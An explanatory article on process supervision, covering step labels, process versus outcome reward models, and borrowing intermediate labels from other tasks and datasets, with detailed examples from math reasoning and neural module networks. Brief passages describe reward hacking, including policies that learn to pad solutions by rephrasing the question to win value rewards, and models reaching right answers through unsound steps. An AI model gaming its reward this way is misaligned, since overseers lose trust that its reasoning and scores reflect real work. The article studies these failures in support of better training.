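# Borrowing intermediate-step labels from related tasks to train AI reasoning

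## What step labels are and why developers borrow them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually work through a hard problem by writing out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can train such a model with outcome supervision, which rewards it based only on whether the final answer is right, or with process supervision, which judges each step of the reasoning. Step judgments carry more information, but few people can check mathematics, chemistry or law line by line, and the work is slow. Many developers therefore borrow step judgments from elsewhere, such as a different subject in which people have already done the checking.

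A step here means one unit of a model's written reasoning, often a single line, that someone can judge on its own. In a system built from separate modules, one operation by one module also counts as a step. A step label is a judgment of one step, such as "correct" or "incorrect".

### A right answer from two wrong steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example about a man called Sam who sells bread. Sam wants to sell 120 crates in a week. He closes on Monday and Friday, sells 20 crates over the weekend, 15 on Tuesday, 12 on Wednesday and 18 on Thursday. By how many crates does he miss his target? He sold 65, so the answer is 55. A language model at DeepMind also answered 55. Spread over five steps and lightly reworded, its solution runs as follows:

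1. Sam was closed on Monday and Friday, so the sales to count are 20, 15, 12 and 18.
2. These add up to 55.
3. 120 − 55 = 65.
4. So Sam sold 65 crates.
5. 120 − 65 = 55, so Sam missed his target by 55 crates.

Step 2 contains an addition error, since the four numbers add up to 65. Step 4 confuses the crates left over with the crates sold. Subtracting from 120 twice gives back the original number, so the final answer is the wrong sum from step 2, which happens to equal the true shortfall. If weekend sales had been 30 crates, the same two errors would have given 65 instead of the correct answer, 45.

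Training that checks only the final answer gives this solution full credit and makes the model more likely to write similar ones. The researchers trained the model in the example this way. They sampled many solutions to each problem, kept those that ended in the right number, and trained the model on those.

Step labels would have shown where Sam's solution went wrong. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning one that states something false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Earlier steps count as correct, and the marked step and all later ones count as incorrect. Sam's solution then gets one "correct" followed by four "incorrect". An annotator who judged each step on its own would accept step 3, because 120 − 55 is 65, and would also accept the subtraction in step 5. Both ways of labeling are sensible, but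 a model will learn different things from each.

Cases like Sam's are common enough to matter. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four annotators look for right answers with unsound reasoning in the solutions of a small model trained only on final answers. The largest of their six categories, with 34 cases, covers operations the model applied without checking that they were allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. In 22 cases a bad method produced the right number by coincidence, as with the bread. In 21 the right result appeared abruptly after muddled steps that did not lead to it. The model was also given 1,024 tries at each problem from AIME 2024, an American school competition. It reached a right answer by sound reasoning at least once on only 26.7% of the problems, 31.2 percentage points below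 its score when only the answer counted.

Stronger models also reach right answers through bad reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only by reasoning badly, and gave them to the leading models of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking used unsound reasoning in 4 of its 29 right answers, and the smaller o4-mini did so in 12 of 25. The questions were chosen to be tricky, so these rates are a poor guide to how the models reason on ordinary problems.

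### Turning step labels into a score

Annotators cannot read every solution a model writes, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate the annotators' judgments. The model that writes the solutions is called the policy when it is being trained by reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded outputs more likely.

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from final answers. It reads a question and a whole solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is right. Its training data cost little wherever an answer key exists, because a program can compare each sampled answer with the key. A process reward model (PRM) learns from step labels and scores every step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the score of step t in a way that amounts to

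pₜ = PRM([q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁], sₜ),

where q is the question and s₁ to sₜ are the steps so far. The PRM therefore judges each step in the light of what came before it. For a whole solution S of k steps, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, write PRM(S) ∈ [0,1]ᵏ: k steps go in, and k scores between 0 and 1 come out.

To compare two solutions, a developer has to turn each list of scores into one number. Zeng and colleagues define three such aggregation rules:

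- Minimum: min(p₁, …, pₖ), the score of the worst step.
- Last step: pₖ, the score of the final step.
- Average: (p₁ + … + pₖ) / k.

The right rule for turning step scores into a solution score depends on what the labels meant, and the choice can change the verdict. Suppose a PRM gives Sam's five steps the scores 0.95, 0.10, 0.60, 0.15 and 0.70. The minimum is 0.10, the average is 0.50 and the last-step score is 0.70, so the solution does badly under the first rule and fairly well under the third. A PRM that scores each step on its own might produce numbers like these. A PRM trained on labels of the kind Uesato and colleagues collected, in which every step after the first mistake is incorrect, should give step 5 a low score too, and the last-step score would then be a fair summary of the whole solution.

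A scorer has two uses. The first is to rank solutions that a model has already written. In best-of-N, the developer samples N solutions and keeps the answer of the one with the highest score:

BoN = the answer of the solution Sᵢ that maximises Aggr(Sᵢ),

where Aggr is whichever aggregation rule the developer has chosen. In weighted majority voting, each solution votes for its own answer with its score as the weight:

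WMV = the answer a that maximises the sum of Aggr(Sᵢ) over all solutions Sᵢ ending in a.

Plain majority voting gives every solution a weight of 1 and needs no scorer. If one of four solutions answers 55 with a score of 0.9, and the other three answer 65 with scores of 0.4 each, best-of-N picks 55, while weighted voting picks 65 because its scores add up to 1.2. Best-of-N relies more on the scorer, so a single solution that wrongly gets a high score can decide the result.

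The other use is to reward a policy while it trains. The scores then shape what the model learns to write, so the policy may learn to raise its scores without reasoning any better (reward hacking). A PRM is vulnerable to reward hacking because, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, it is itself a model trained on imperfect labels.

### What the first comparisons found

Uesato and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of outcome and process supervision on a language task, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, which is the share of problems the model got wrong. They also measured trace error, which is the share of right answers, like the one about Sam's bread, in which human annotators found at least one wrong reasoning step.

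One version of the model was trained only on final answers. Another was trained to imitate full solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision even though nobody labels any steps. When each version took the most common answer from 96 samples, the final-answer error was 23.5% for the answers-only version and 22.3% for the imitation version. The trace errors were 19.8% and 11.4%, so the answers-only version was right about as often but more often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. The trace figures are rough because annotators checked 200 solutions per model and did not always agree. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both raters must see a mistake and rises to 31.7% if one is enough.

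The team then trained a PRM on 9,856 human step labels, covering 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, and compared it with an ORM. Both scorers chose among solutions from the imitation-trained model:

| Method of choosing | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, no scorer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Most of the gain came from having a scorer at all. The ORM had apparently learned to check steps, since its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that judging steps was easier for it than working out the answer. They also warn that this may not hold in other subjects, because wrong steps seldom lead to right answers in school mathematics but may do so more often elsewhere. On their evidence, a developer who cares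 only about final answers in a subject like school mathematics has little reason to pay for step labels.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI reached a more favourable result for step labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024). They used harder problems (the MATH dataset, drawn from school competitions), a stronger base model (GPT-4) and far more human labels. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. The team supervised its PRM only up to the first incorrect step. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly 11 labels per solution and 67 per problem. The 2023 preprint gives the raw total before filtering as 1,085,590.

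For the main test, the team sampled up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and used each method to choose one. The chosen solution was correct on 78.2% of problems with the PRM, 72.4% with the ORM, and 69.6% with majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with more samples. Lightman and colleagues used a fourth aggregation rule, multiplying each solution's step scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct. In the preprint, using the minimum step score instead gave 77.6%, so the choice of rule made little difference here.

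Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was confounded. The ORM had about ten times as much training data, while annotators for the PRM had mostly seen solutions chosen because they looked convincing but were wrong. The team therefore repeated the test with smaller models trained on identical solutions, varying only the kind of label. The PRM again did better, at every amount of data. Human labels for this second experiment would have cost too much, so the team used its large PRM to generate them, which means the paper's best-controlled evidence for step labels comes from model-generated labels.

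The paper's scores are now far out of date, but it did much to establish the view that PRMs beat ORMs. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) disputes that view after comparing both types of scorer in 14 subjects, and argues that the evidence for it comes mostly from mathematics and closely related subjects.

### Why developers borrow, and from where

PRM800K covers only one subject. A developer who wants a PRM for contract law would have to collect new labels from lawyers. Even labeling school arithmetic requires careful recruitment. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidate annotators and accepted 21. They later discarded the work of four, about a fifth of the training labels, because it disagreed too often with other annotators' labels. They used only one dataset partly because of the up-front cost of finding capable annotators.

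The labeling work also grows with the length of the reasoning. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that solutions in two common test sets average 7.1 and 13.4 steps, and that each step needs a label, whereas an ORM needs one label for the whole solution. Models have become more capable, but *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes human step annotation as reliable but expensive and hard to scale.

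Developers usually get around this by borrowing labels from a related task, called the source task, to train the model for the task it is meant to do, called the target task. They borrow in three main ways.

Developers can reuse human labels from another subject. A PRM trained on PRM800K can score a biology or law solution as readily as an algebra solution, but Zeng and colleagues found that PRMs trained on mathematics helped much less outside mathematics and closely related subjects. The PRM800K labels are careful and already paid for, but they record what makes a step valid in competition mathematics.

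Developers can take exact labels from a task that a machine can check. Zheng and colleagues describe FoVer, a method that generates step labels with Z3, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true at once, and Isabelle, a program that verifies formal proofs. The labels require no human annotation and are accurate for the source task. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) places this work among the more recent in a line of research that began with human labels and moved to automated ones. It is still an open question whether a scorer that has learned to detect broken logical deductions will also detect bad inferences in ordinary prose, where no program can check them.

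Developers can also have a rule or another model label the steps, which produces heuristic labels. Uesato and colleagues tried a rule from earlier research that labels a step by matching the result of its calculation as text. The final-answer error was 15.9% with a scorer trained on these borrowed labels, higher than the 14.8% with an ORM that had no step labels and the 14.1% with human step labels. Another common rule is continuation sampling, which has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it gets the right answer.

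Labels from a capable model can do better. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check each solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer, then took a majority vote on each step. They also labelled 788 steps by hand without looking at the model's verdicts. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

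## An early complete case: borrowed labels in modular question-answering systems

Researchers were borrowing step labels for question-answering systems before PRMs, a later form of the same idea, became common. Between 2019 and 2021, Nitish Gupta, Sameer Singh, Matt Gardner and co-authors took labels from a related dataset and from a rule of thumb, trained systems on them, and measured whether each step had learned to do what it was meant to do. These systems are now obsolete. *Modular Visual Question Answering via Code Generation* (Subramanian, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) replaced trained modules with generated Python programs that call ready-made vision models. *Explain Before You Answer* (Ke, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) traces the field from there to models that reason and use tools themselves. But each step in the older systems was a separate component with a stated purpose, so the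 effect of borrowed labels is unusually easy to see.

### How a neural module network answers a question

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced a design in which a parser turns a question into a small program, and each operation in the program is a separate neural network called a module. Modules are reusable, so every question about dogs uses the same dog-finding module.

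To count the black dogs in a photo, the program is `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`, which runs from the inside out:

1. An object detector proposes boxes around things in the photo, and `find[dogs]` gives each box a probability of containing a dog.
2. `filter[black]` lowers the probability of every box whose contents are not black.
3. `count` turns the remaining probabilities into a number.

Suppose the photo shows three dogs, two of them black. If the modules work as intended, `find` picks out three boxes, `filter` keeps two, and `count` returns 2. But `find` could also pick out only the two black dogs, leaving `filter` nothing to remove. A `count` module with access to the photo could even count the black dogs directly, without using the other modules' outputs. The answer is 2 each time, so training on answers alone does not favour the intended division of labour. This can cause errors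 when another question reuses a module. For example, a `find[dogs]` that returns only black dogs will lead to a wrong answer to "How many dogs are there?"

Andreas and colleagues trained all their modules jointly on answers and expected them to specialise naturally as a result, but later evidence was less encouraging. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) cites experiments in which modules learned the correct structure only with strong regularisers, which are extra training terms that steer a model away from unwanted solutions. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review, describes a network in which one module ended up as a preprocessing step instead of doing its assigned task.

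Modern text encoders make the problem worse because they mix information between words. In the phrase "red car", the encoder's representation of "car" may also carry "red", so `find[car]` can search for red cars even though the program gave it only "car". *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) shows a `find[llamas]` module that missed every llama in a photo. The sentence also contained "eating", so the module was presumably looking for llamas that were eating.

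### Labels from a neighbouring image dataset

Subramanian and colleagues wanted better modules for NLVR2, a dataset in which a model sees two photos and a sentence and decides whether the sentence is true. A true-or-false answer says very little about what each module should have returned. GQA, another dataset of questions about photos, offered more. Its questions come with programs, and its photos come from Visual Genome, a collection with human annotations of the objects in each image. The team borrowed labels from it as follows:

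1. They selected GQA questions that ask whether something exists and need only `find` and `filter`, such as "Are there any red cars?"
2. For each operation they looked up the Visual Genome boxes it should return: all the cars for `find`, the red ones for `filter`.
3. They compared these boxes with the ones the object detector had proposed. A proposed box counted as positive if its overlap with a correct box was above 0.75, and as negative if it was below 0.25.
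4. They trained the two modules on these labels, together with the GQA answers.
5. They then trained the whole network on NLVR2, using programs and answers but no step labels.

Overlap here means the area two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If a correct box and a proposed box are both 100 pixels square, and the proposed box sits 10 pixels to the right, the overlap is 9,000 / 11,000, or 0.82, and the proposed box is positive. At 30 pixels the overlap is 0.54 and the box gets no label. At 70 pixels it is 0.18 and the box is negative. The gap between the thresholds keeps doubtful cases out of training.

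Subramanian and colleagues built on LXMERT, a model for images and text that Tan and Bansal (2019) had already trained on about a million GQA questions with their answers. That training did not include GQA's programs or object annotations, so the labels for `find` and `filter` added new information. However, Subramanian and colleagues report no version that got the extra GQA training with answers only, so some of the gain they measured could come from the extra training itself.

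### Labels from a rule about the nearest number

For text, the target was DROP (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 96,567 questions about Wikipedia passages, many of them summaries of American football games. The dataset supplies answers but no intermediate steps. *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (Gupta, Lin and colleagues, 2019) introduced modules for about a quarter of the dataset.

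One typical question is "How many yards was the longest touchdown?" Its program is `find-num(find-max-num(find[touchdown]))`. The `find` module marks every touchdown in the passage, `find-max-num` keeps the one with the largest number attached, and `find-num` returns that number. The answer gives the length of the longest touchdown but no information about the others, so a model can learn to mark only the longest one in the `find` step.

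Gupta and colleagues responded with a rule for questions like this one. It finds each "touchdown" in the passage, takes the nearest number, and treats those numbers as the correct output of `find-num`. Similar rules covered some questions about dates and comparisons. Together, the rules supplied module labels for 1,000 of the 20,000 training questions, or 5%.

In football summaries the nearest number is often the right one, as in "a 40-yard touchdown pass". It goes wrong in a passage like this invented one:

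> Reyes scored on a 12-yard touchdown run. After the break, Cole returned a kick 80 yards down the left sideline for a touchdown with 3 minutes to play.

The two touchdowns covered 12 and 80 yards. The rule returns 12 and 3, because "3" is two words from the second "touchdown" and "80" is eight words away. Comparing the label with the answer reveals this error, since the longest touchdown was 80 yards and the rule's numbers give 12. If Cole had run only 8 yards, the correct answer would also be 12, so the comparison would not reveal that the label was still wrong.

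Gupta and colleagues also used a more general hint that needs no labels: the details of an event usually lie near the place where the text mentions it. They turned this into a penalty during training,

H = −Σᵢ log( Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ), with j running over the numbers within ten words of word i,

where Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that `find-num` gives to number j when it starts from word i. (Strictly, the window is ten tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The penalty grows when attention goes to distant numbers, but it does not favour any particular number nearby. In the invented passage both 80 and 3 fall inside the window around the second "touchdown", so the model can still learn from answers which one to use. Matching penalties applied to dates and to other details, such as who scored.

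The team tested the penalty and the module labels by leaving each out. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, on a scale from 0 to 100. They ran the test with a small text encoder trained from scratch and with BERT, a larger pre-trained one:

| Extra supervision | F1, small encoder | F1, BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness penalty and module labels | 73.1 | 77.4 |
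| Nearness penalty only | 71.8 | 76.3 |
| Module labels only | 57.3 | training failed |

The module labels added about one point, while the penalty added almost 16 points with the small encoder. Coverage may explain part of the difference, because the penalty applied throughout training and the labels covered only one question in twenty. Even so, a developer with time for only one of the two should have chosen the penalty.

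Gupta and colleagues had picked these questions because their modules could handle them, so the selection favoured the system. In *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning*, Saha, Joty and Hoi (2021) retrained the same system on all the DROP questions with numerical answers. It got 58.1% right with every kind of rule-made label, 17.5% without the module-output labels, and 11.7% with no rule-made labels. On the narrower selection, the corresponding figures were 68.6%, 54.3% and 62.1%.

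Oddly, removing one kind of label did more damage on the narrower selection than removing all of them. Saha and colleagues suspect that another kind, which marks the words of the question the parser should attend to, misleads the model when it lacks the rest. They also warn that this test had only 800 questions. Their results still suggest that the one-point gain is a poor measure of what the labels contribute on more varied questions. However, rules for such questions are hard to write, and Saha and colleagues' own system reached 51.0% on the wider set when trained on answers alone.

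### Checking the modules themselves

Subramanian and colleagues measured faithfulness, the degree to which each module returns what its name describes, because answer scores cannot show whether `find` finds dogs. They ran the correct program for each test question so that parsing mistakes would not lower the modules' scores.

For images, experts drew the boxes that each module should return for 536 NLVR2 examples. Precision is the share of a module's chosen boxes that match an expert's box, and recall is the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. Faithfulness F1 combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the detector does not always propose a suitable box, perfect modules would have scored only 0.89.

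The team also varied the architecture. Their most flexible `count` module took the visual features of each box as input. A second version added up the probabilities. A third, the graph counter, discounted overlapping boxes but did not receive their visual features. In some versions the team also decontextualised the word inputs by blanking out the rest of the sentence before encoding a module's own words.

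| Design | Accuracy | Faithfulness F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Summing counter | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph counter, decontextualised words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph counter, GQA labels | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph counter, decontextualised words and GQA labels | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The borrowed labels account for only part of the rise in faithfulness from 0.11 to the best score, 0.47. Changing the counter, without any step labels, raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.28 but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Adding the GQA labels to the graph counter version raised faithfulness by another 0.08 and left accuracy unchanged. The labels helped more in the decontextualised version, where they raised faithfulness by 0.14 and accuracy by 1.4 points. Perhaps `find` learns more from its labels when it no longer has access to the words meant for `filter`.

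The size of the gain also depends on the scoring method. The table averages over examples, but Subramanian and colleagues also tried three other scoring methods. Across all four, the GQA labels raised the graph counter's score by between 0.04 and 0.09, and the version with both changes always scored highest. That version still did poorly on rare objects. Its `find` score was 0.71 on dogs but 0.05 on safety pins.

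Aissa, Ferecatu and Crucianu (2023), in *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning*, later showed that the method of converting boxes into labels can also affect accuracy. They trained and tested modules on GQA itself, so the modules did not have to transfer between datasets. Labelling only the best-matching box gave 59.8% accuracy, against 56.3% for labelling every box above an overlap threshold. When they also fed modules the correct inputs early in training, both versions reached about 63% and the difference almost disappeared.

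On DROP, Subramanian and colleagues had 215 questions with the correct passage spans marked for each module. Their measure there is an error, so lower is better:

I = −Σᵢ log(probability the module gives to correct span i).

If a module should mark two touchdowns and gives each a probability of 0.5, its error is 2 × 0.69, or about 1.4. This is the lowest possible error for two spans, because the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. If it gives 0.98 to one touchdown and 0.01 to the other, the error rises to about 4.6.

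The rule-made module labels cut the average error from 11.2 to 6.5, while answer F1 rose only from 65.3 to 65.7. This comparison isolates the effect of the labels better than the image comparison does, because both versions had the same modules and program supervision. The labels also helped modules that received none. `find`'s error fell from 13.7 to 7.6, probably because `find-num` cannot return a number for every touchdown unless `find` has marked them all.

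Architecture also mattered for text. One version without program supervision had a module that could answer directly from the passage and skip the reasoning. Removing that module cut the error from 9.5 to 6.9 without any module labels, but it also lowered answer F1 by 2.7 points.

### Faithfulness and unfamiliar questions

If each module performs its intended function, the modules should also work in combinations absent from training. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on both datasets and got opposite results.

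For text, they trained the system on questions that involve "maximum" and "greater than", then tested it on "minimum" and "less than". They supplied the correct programs in both cases. Answer F1 was 32.3 without the module labels and 78.3 with them. Labels that cover every touchdown, for example, discourage the model from learning to mark only the longest one, a shortcut that fails when a question asks for the shortest.

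For images, they tested three kinds of unfamiliar program: longer ones, ones with more `filter` steps, and ones that combined two modules that had never appeared together. The more faithful models did no better on these, and the least faithful one, which had the flexible counter, tended to generalise best.

The image test is weaker evidence about borrowed labels, because the most faithful model differed from its rivals in its counter and word inputs as well as its labels. Those design choices can affect generalisation by themselves. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, found large differences on three other image datasets when they varied how finely they divided a network into modules. A flexible counter may also compensate for mistakes by `find` and `filter`, whereas a counter without access to the photo can only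 use their output. The text result is strong evidence that labels help when they block the particular shortcut that the new questions expose, but much weaker evidence that faithful modules generalise better everywhere.

### Sharing supervision between paired questions

Rules like the nearest-number one commit to a specific output, which may be wrong. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, avoided this by comparing questions with each other. "What was the shortest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?" both need `find[field goals]`, and on the same passage that step should return the same thing. If a and b are the two outputs, the training penalty is

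KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a),

where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is zero when the outputs agree, and nobody has to know the correct output.

The second question doesn't need an answer either, so the team could make up new ones. They found 7,018 pairs already in the data, wrote others from templates (pairing "Who scored the longest touchdown?" with "What were the touchdowns?", for example), and generated the rest with a question-writing model. With all three sources, answer F1 rose from 70.3 to 73.5 and the faithfulness error fell from 46.3 to 13.0, without any rule-made module labels. (The earlier paper evidently combined its module scores differently, so its figures of 11.2 and 6.5 are not comparable.) The system also improved on new combinations of operations, with F1 on unfamiliar arithmetic questions rising from 29.5 to 47.2.

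Agreement does not guarantee correctness, however, since two modules can agree on the same mistake. Gupta and colleagues showed this by training on questions about the longest event, the shortest event and the number of events, and varying which of them got partners:

| Questions with partners | F1 on counting questions | Faithfulness error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| Longest and shortest | 39.7 | 56.5 |
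| Longest and counting | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| All three | 58.8 | 25.9 |

When only the longest-event and counting questions had partners, the model could mark just the longest field goal for both "Who kicked the longest field goal?" and its partner, "What were the field goals?" The outputs agreed, so the model avoided the penalty. This no longer worked once the shortest-event questions had the same partner, because the partner's output could not match both the longest and the shortest field goal.

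The same idea can also help a system choose its program. In *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021) rewarded a parser for translating a phrase, such as "a yellow object above a black object", the same way in different sentences. They first had to redesign the programming language, because the old one sometimes required different code for the same phrase. They tested the parser on NLVR, an earlier dataset with drawings of coloured shapes, and measured how often it judged a sentence correctly for all four of its images. The redesign alone raised this score from 61.3% to 69.6%, and adding the consistency reward raised it to 71.0%.

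## Matching what a label means in the source task to what the target task needs

A label for `find[dogs]` had a clear meaning because the module's name specified what it should return, but steps in a written solution have no such specification. Two datasets may both mark a step "good" when one set of annotators meant that the algebra was right and the other meant that the step was worth taking. Anyone who borrows labels therefore first has to find out what "good" meant in the source task. If the target task needs it to mean something else, a model can learn the wrong thing from this label mismatch even when the labels are accurate.

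### Four meanings of a good step

Most step labels have one of four meanings, or a mixture of them. In the formulas, q is the question and s₁ to sₜ are the steps so far.

- Validity: step sₜ follows from the question and the earlier steps, or at least does not contradict them.
- Value: Vₜ = Pr(the final answer is right | q, s₁, …, sₜ), the chance that a solution beginning this way will end in the right answer.
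- Progress: Aₜ = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁, the change that the step makes to that chance. V₀ is the chance before the first step.
- Support: the evidence that the step relies on, such as a retrieved document, bears out its factual claims.

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) uses a similar list. It groups value and progress together as utility and adds coherence, or whether earlier steps have introduced everything the step uses.

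Value always depends on which model continues the solution, since a strong model may recover from a mistake that a weak one can't. Developers usually estimate value by continuation sampling. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) labelled the same 1,000 solutions this way with two different models, and the labels matched on only 79% of steps.

You can't tell from a scorer's name which meaning it learned. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers use "PRM" both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that predict eventual success. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the term for predictors of eventual success. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reserves it for models that judge correctness and warns that training on sampled continuations mixes the two meanings.

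Published results suggest that skill at one kind of judgment carries over only partly to another. Lee and Hockenmaier found that evaluators' scores for validity and support were only weakly correlated on commonsense questions. In mathematics, models trained on value labels were significantly worse at finding invalid steps than models trained from the same base model on validity labels. Value and validity can still work well together, since training only on examples that passed both tests produced a strong scorer.

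### One solution, four sets of labels

An invented example is the question "How old did the architect of the Arden Bridge turn in the year it opened?" A search returns three documents. According to Document 1, the architect was Ida Voss and the bridge opened in 1931. Document 2 is a biography of Voss, who was born in 1889. Document 3 is about a painter, also called Ida Voss, who was born in 1902. The right answer is 42.

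Suppose a model has a 0.60 chance of answering correctly before it starts, and writes this solution:

| Step | Valid? | V | Progress | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. I need the architect's age in the opening year. | Yes | 0.60 | 0.00 | No factual claim |
| 2. Ida Voss designed the bridge, which opened in 1931 (document 1). | Yes | 0.80 | +0.20 | Yes |
| 3. She was born in 1889 (document 2), and 1931 − 1889 = 52. | No | 0.50 | −0.30 | Yes |
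| 4. So she turned 52 in the opening year. | Yes | 0.40 | −0.10 | No |
| 5. But 1889 + 52 = 1941, so that subtraction was wrong. | Yes | 0.95 | +0.55 | No factual claim |
| 6. 1931 − 1889 = 42, so she turned 42. | Yes | 1.00 | +0.05 | Yes |

Step 1 is valid but useless. Step 3 takes the right birth year from the right document and then subtracts wrongly, so it is supported but invalid. Step 4 is valid because it follows from step 3, but the documents contradict it.

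Some researchers would reject the "Yes" for step 4. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) argues that the correctness of a single step is ill-defined after an error, because later steps inherit the mistake. It instead labels the whole solution up to each step, so everything after the first error counts as wrong, as in Uesato and colleagues' labels. Steps 5 and 6 would therefore also be labeled wrong, even though they recover the correct answer.

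Now compare a second solution with three steps. It takes the architect's name and the opening year from document 1, takes the birth year 1902 from document 3, and concludes that Voss turned 29. Each step is consistent with the ones before it, so all three are valid. But the second and third are about the wrong Ida Voss. Suppose V is 0.80, 0.20 and 0.00 after the three steps. Averaging each kind of label, and leaving out steps that make no factual claim when averaging support, gives these scores:

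| Meaning | First solution (answer 42) | Second solution (answer 29) |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Value | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Progress | +0.07 | −0.20 |
| Support | 0.75 | 0.33 |

Ranking by validity places the wrong answer higher, while ranking by any of the other three places the right answer higher. Taking the minimum instead of the average would not help, because the first solution contains an invalid step and the second does not.

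Progress across the steps of the first solution adds up to 0.40, which is 1 − V₀, and every correct solution to this question has the same total. Total progress therefore cannot distinguish a clean solution from one that goes wrong and then recovers. A developer who cares about that difference has to look at individual steps.

### Why progress can be a better target than value

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, make the main case for progress labels. They start with beam search, in which a program extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the most promising. In their example, one candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and another raises it by 0.20. Suppose the first takes that chance, V, from 0.60 to 0.55 and the second takes it from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by V keeps the first step because the steps before it had already made success more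 likely, whereas ranking by progress, the change in V, keeps the second.

Value labels can also reward padding. If a strong model can solve the problem from any point, V stays high after a step that just restates the question. Setlur and colleagues found that training on such values produced policies that only rephrased the question and never solved it. A progress label for the same step would be about zero.

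The choice of model for measuring progress, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover, also matters. They show that if the prover is the policy itself, adding its progress scores gives the same training update as rewarding final answers alone. From almost every position, a very weak prover fails and a very strong one succeeds, so measured progress is small with either.

Their formula for a prover that gets K attempts shows how the measured value of a step depends on K. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the prover can recognise a right answer, K attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With four attempts, a step that raises p from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the prover's chance of success from 0.34 to 0.76, a clear signal. With 32 attempts, the same step raises it from 0.97 to almost 1, so the step looks nearly worthless.

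Setlur and colleagues tested the idea on competition mathematics with models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They scored each step by its value under the policy plus a weighted amount of progress under the prover. Beam search with these scores was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an ORM, but that comparison changes both the search method and the score. In a closer comparison, beam search on value alone needed about eight times as much computation for the same performance. In reinforcement learning, the combined score gave over 7% higher accuracy than outcome rewards. The best prover was often not the strongest model. For example, the 9-billion-parameter model guided the 27-billion-parameter model better than the larger model guided itself.

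These experiments measured success by final answers, and the argument depends on that goal. Setlur and colleagues say that a policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer. Progress labels therefore suit a target task where only the answer matters, but are a poor choice for a tool that should show readers where the reasoning goes wrong.

### Tying step scores to the outcome

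A developer may want scores that locate errors and also predict the final answer. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose conditional reward modelling for this purpose. Their model predicts h(t), the probability that step t puts the solution in a wrong state, given that no earlier step has done so. A wrong state is one from which the solution will not reach the right answer. The chance that the solution is still on course after step t is then

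S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)),

and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). If a three-step solution has error probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, S(3) is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. The step rewards are −0.11, −0.69 and −0.22, and they add up to log 0.36. Each step's share of the blame is therefore explicit, and S has the same meaning in every solution, so a developer can compare scores between solutions.

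Training uses both the final answer and the position of the first wrong state. The position labels greatly improved accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues chose among 128 solutions to each problem in a 500-problem mathematics test, accuracy was 38.2% without these labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 56.6% with all of them. This design can therefore still help a lot when few reliable first-error labels are available.

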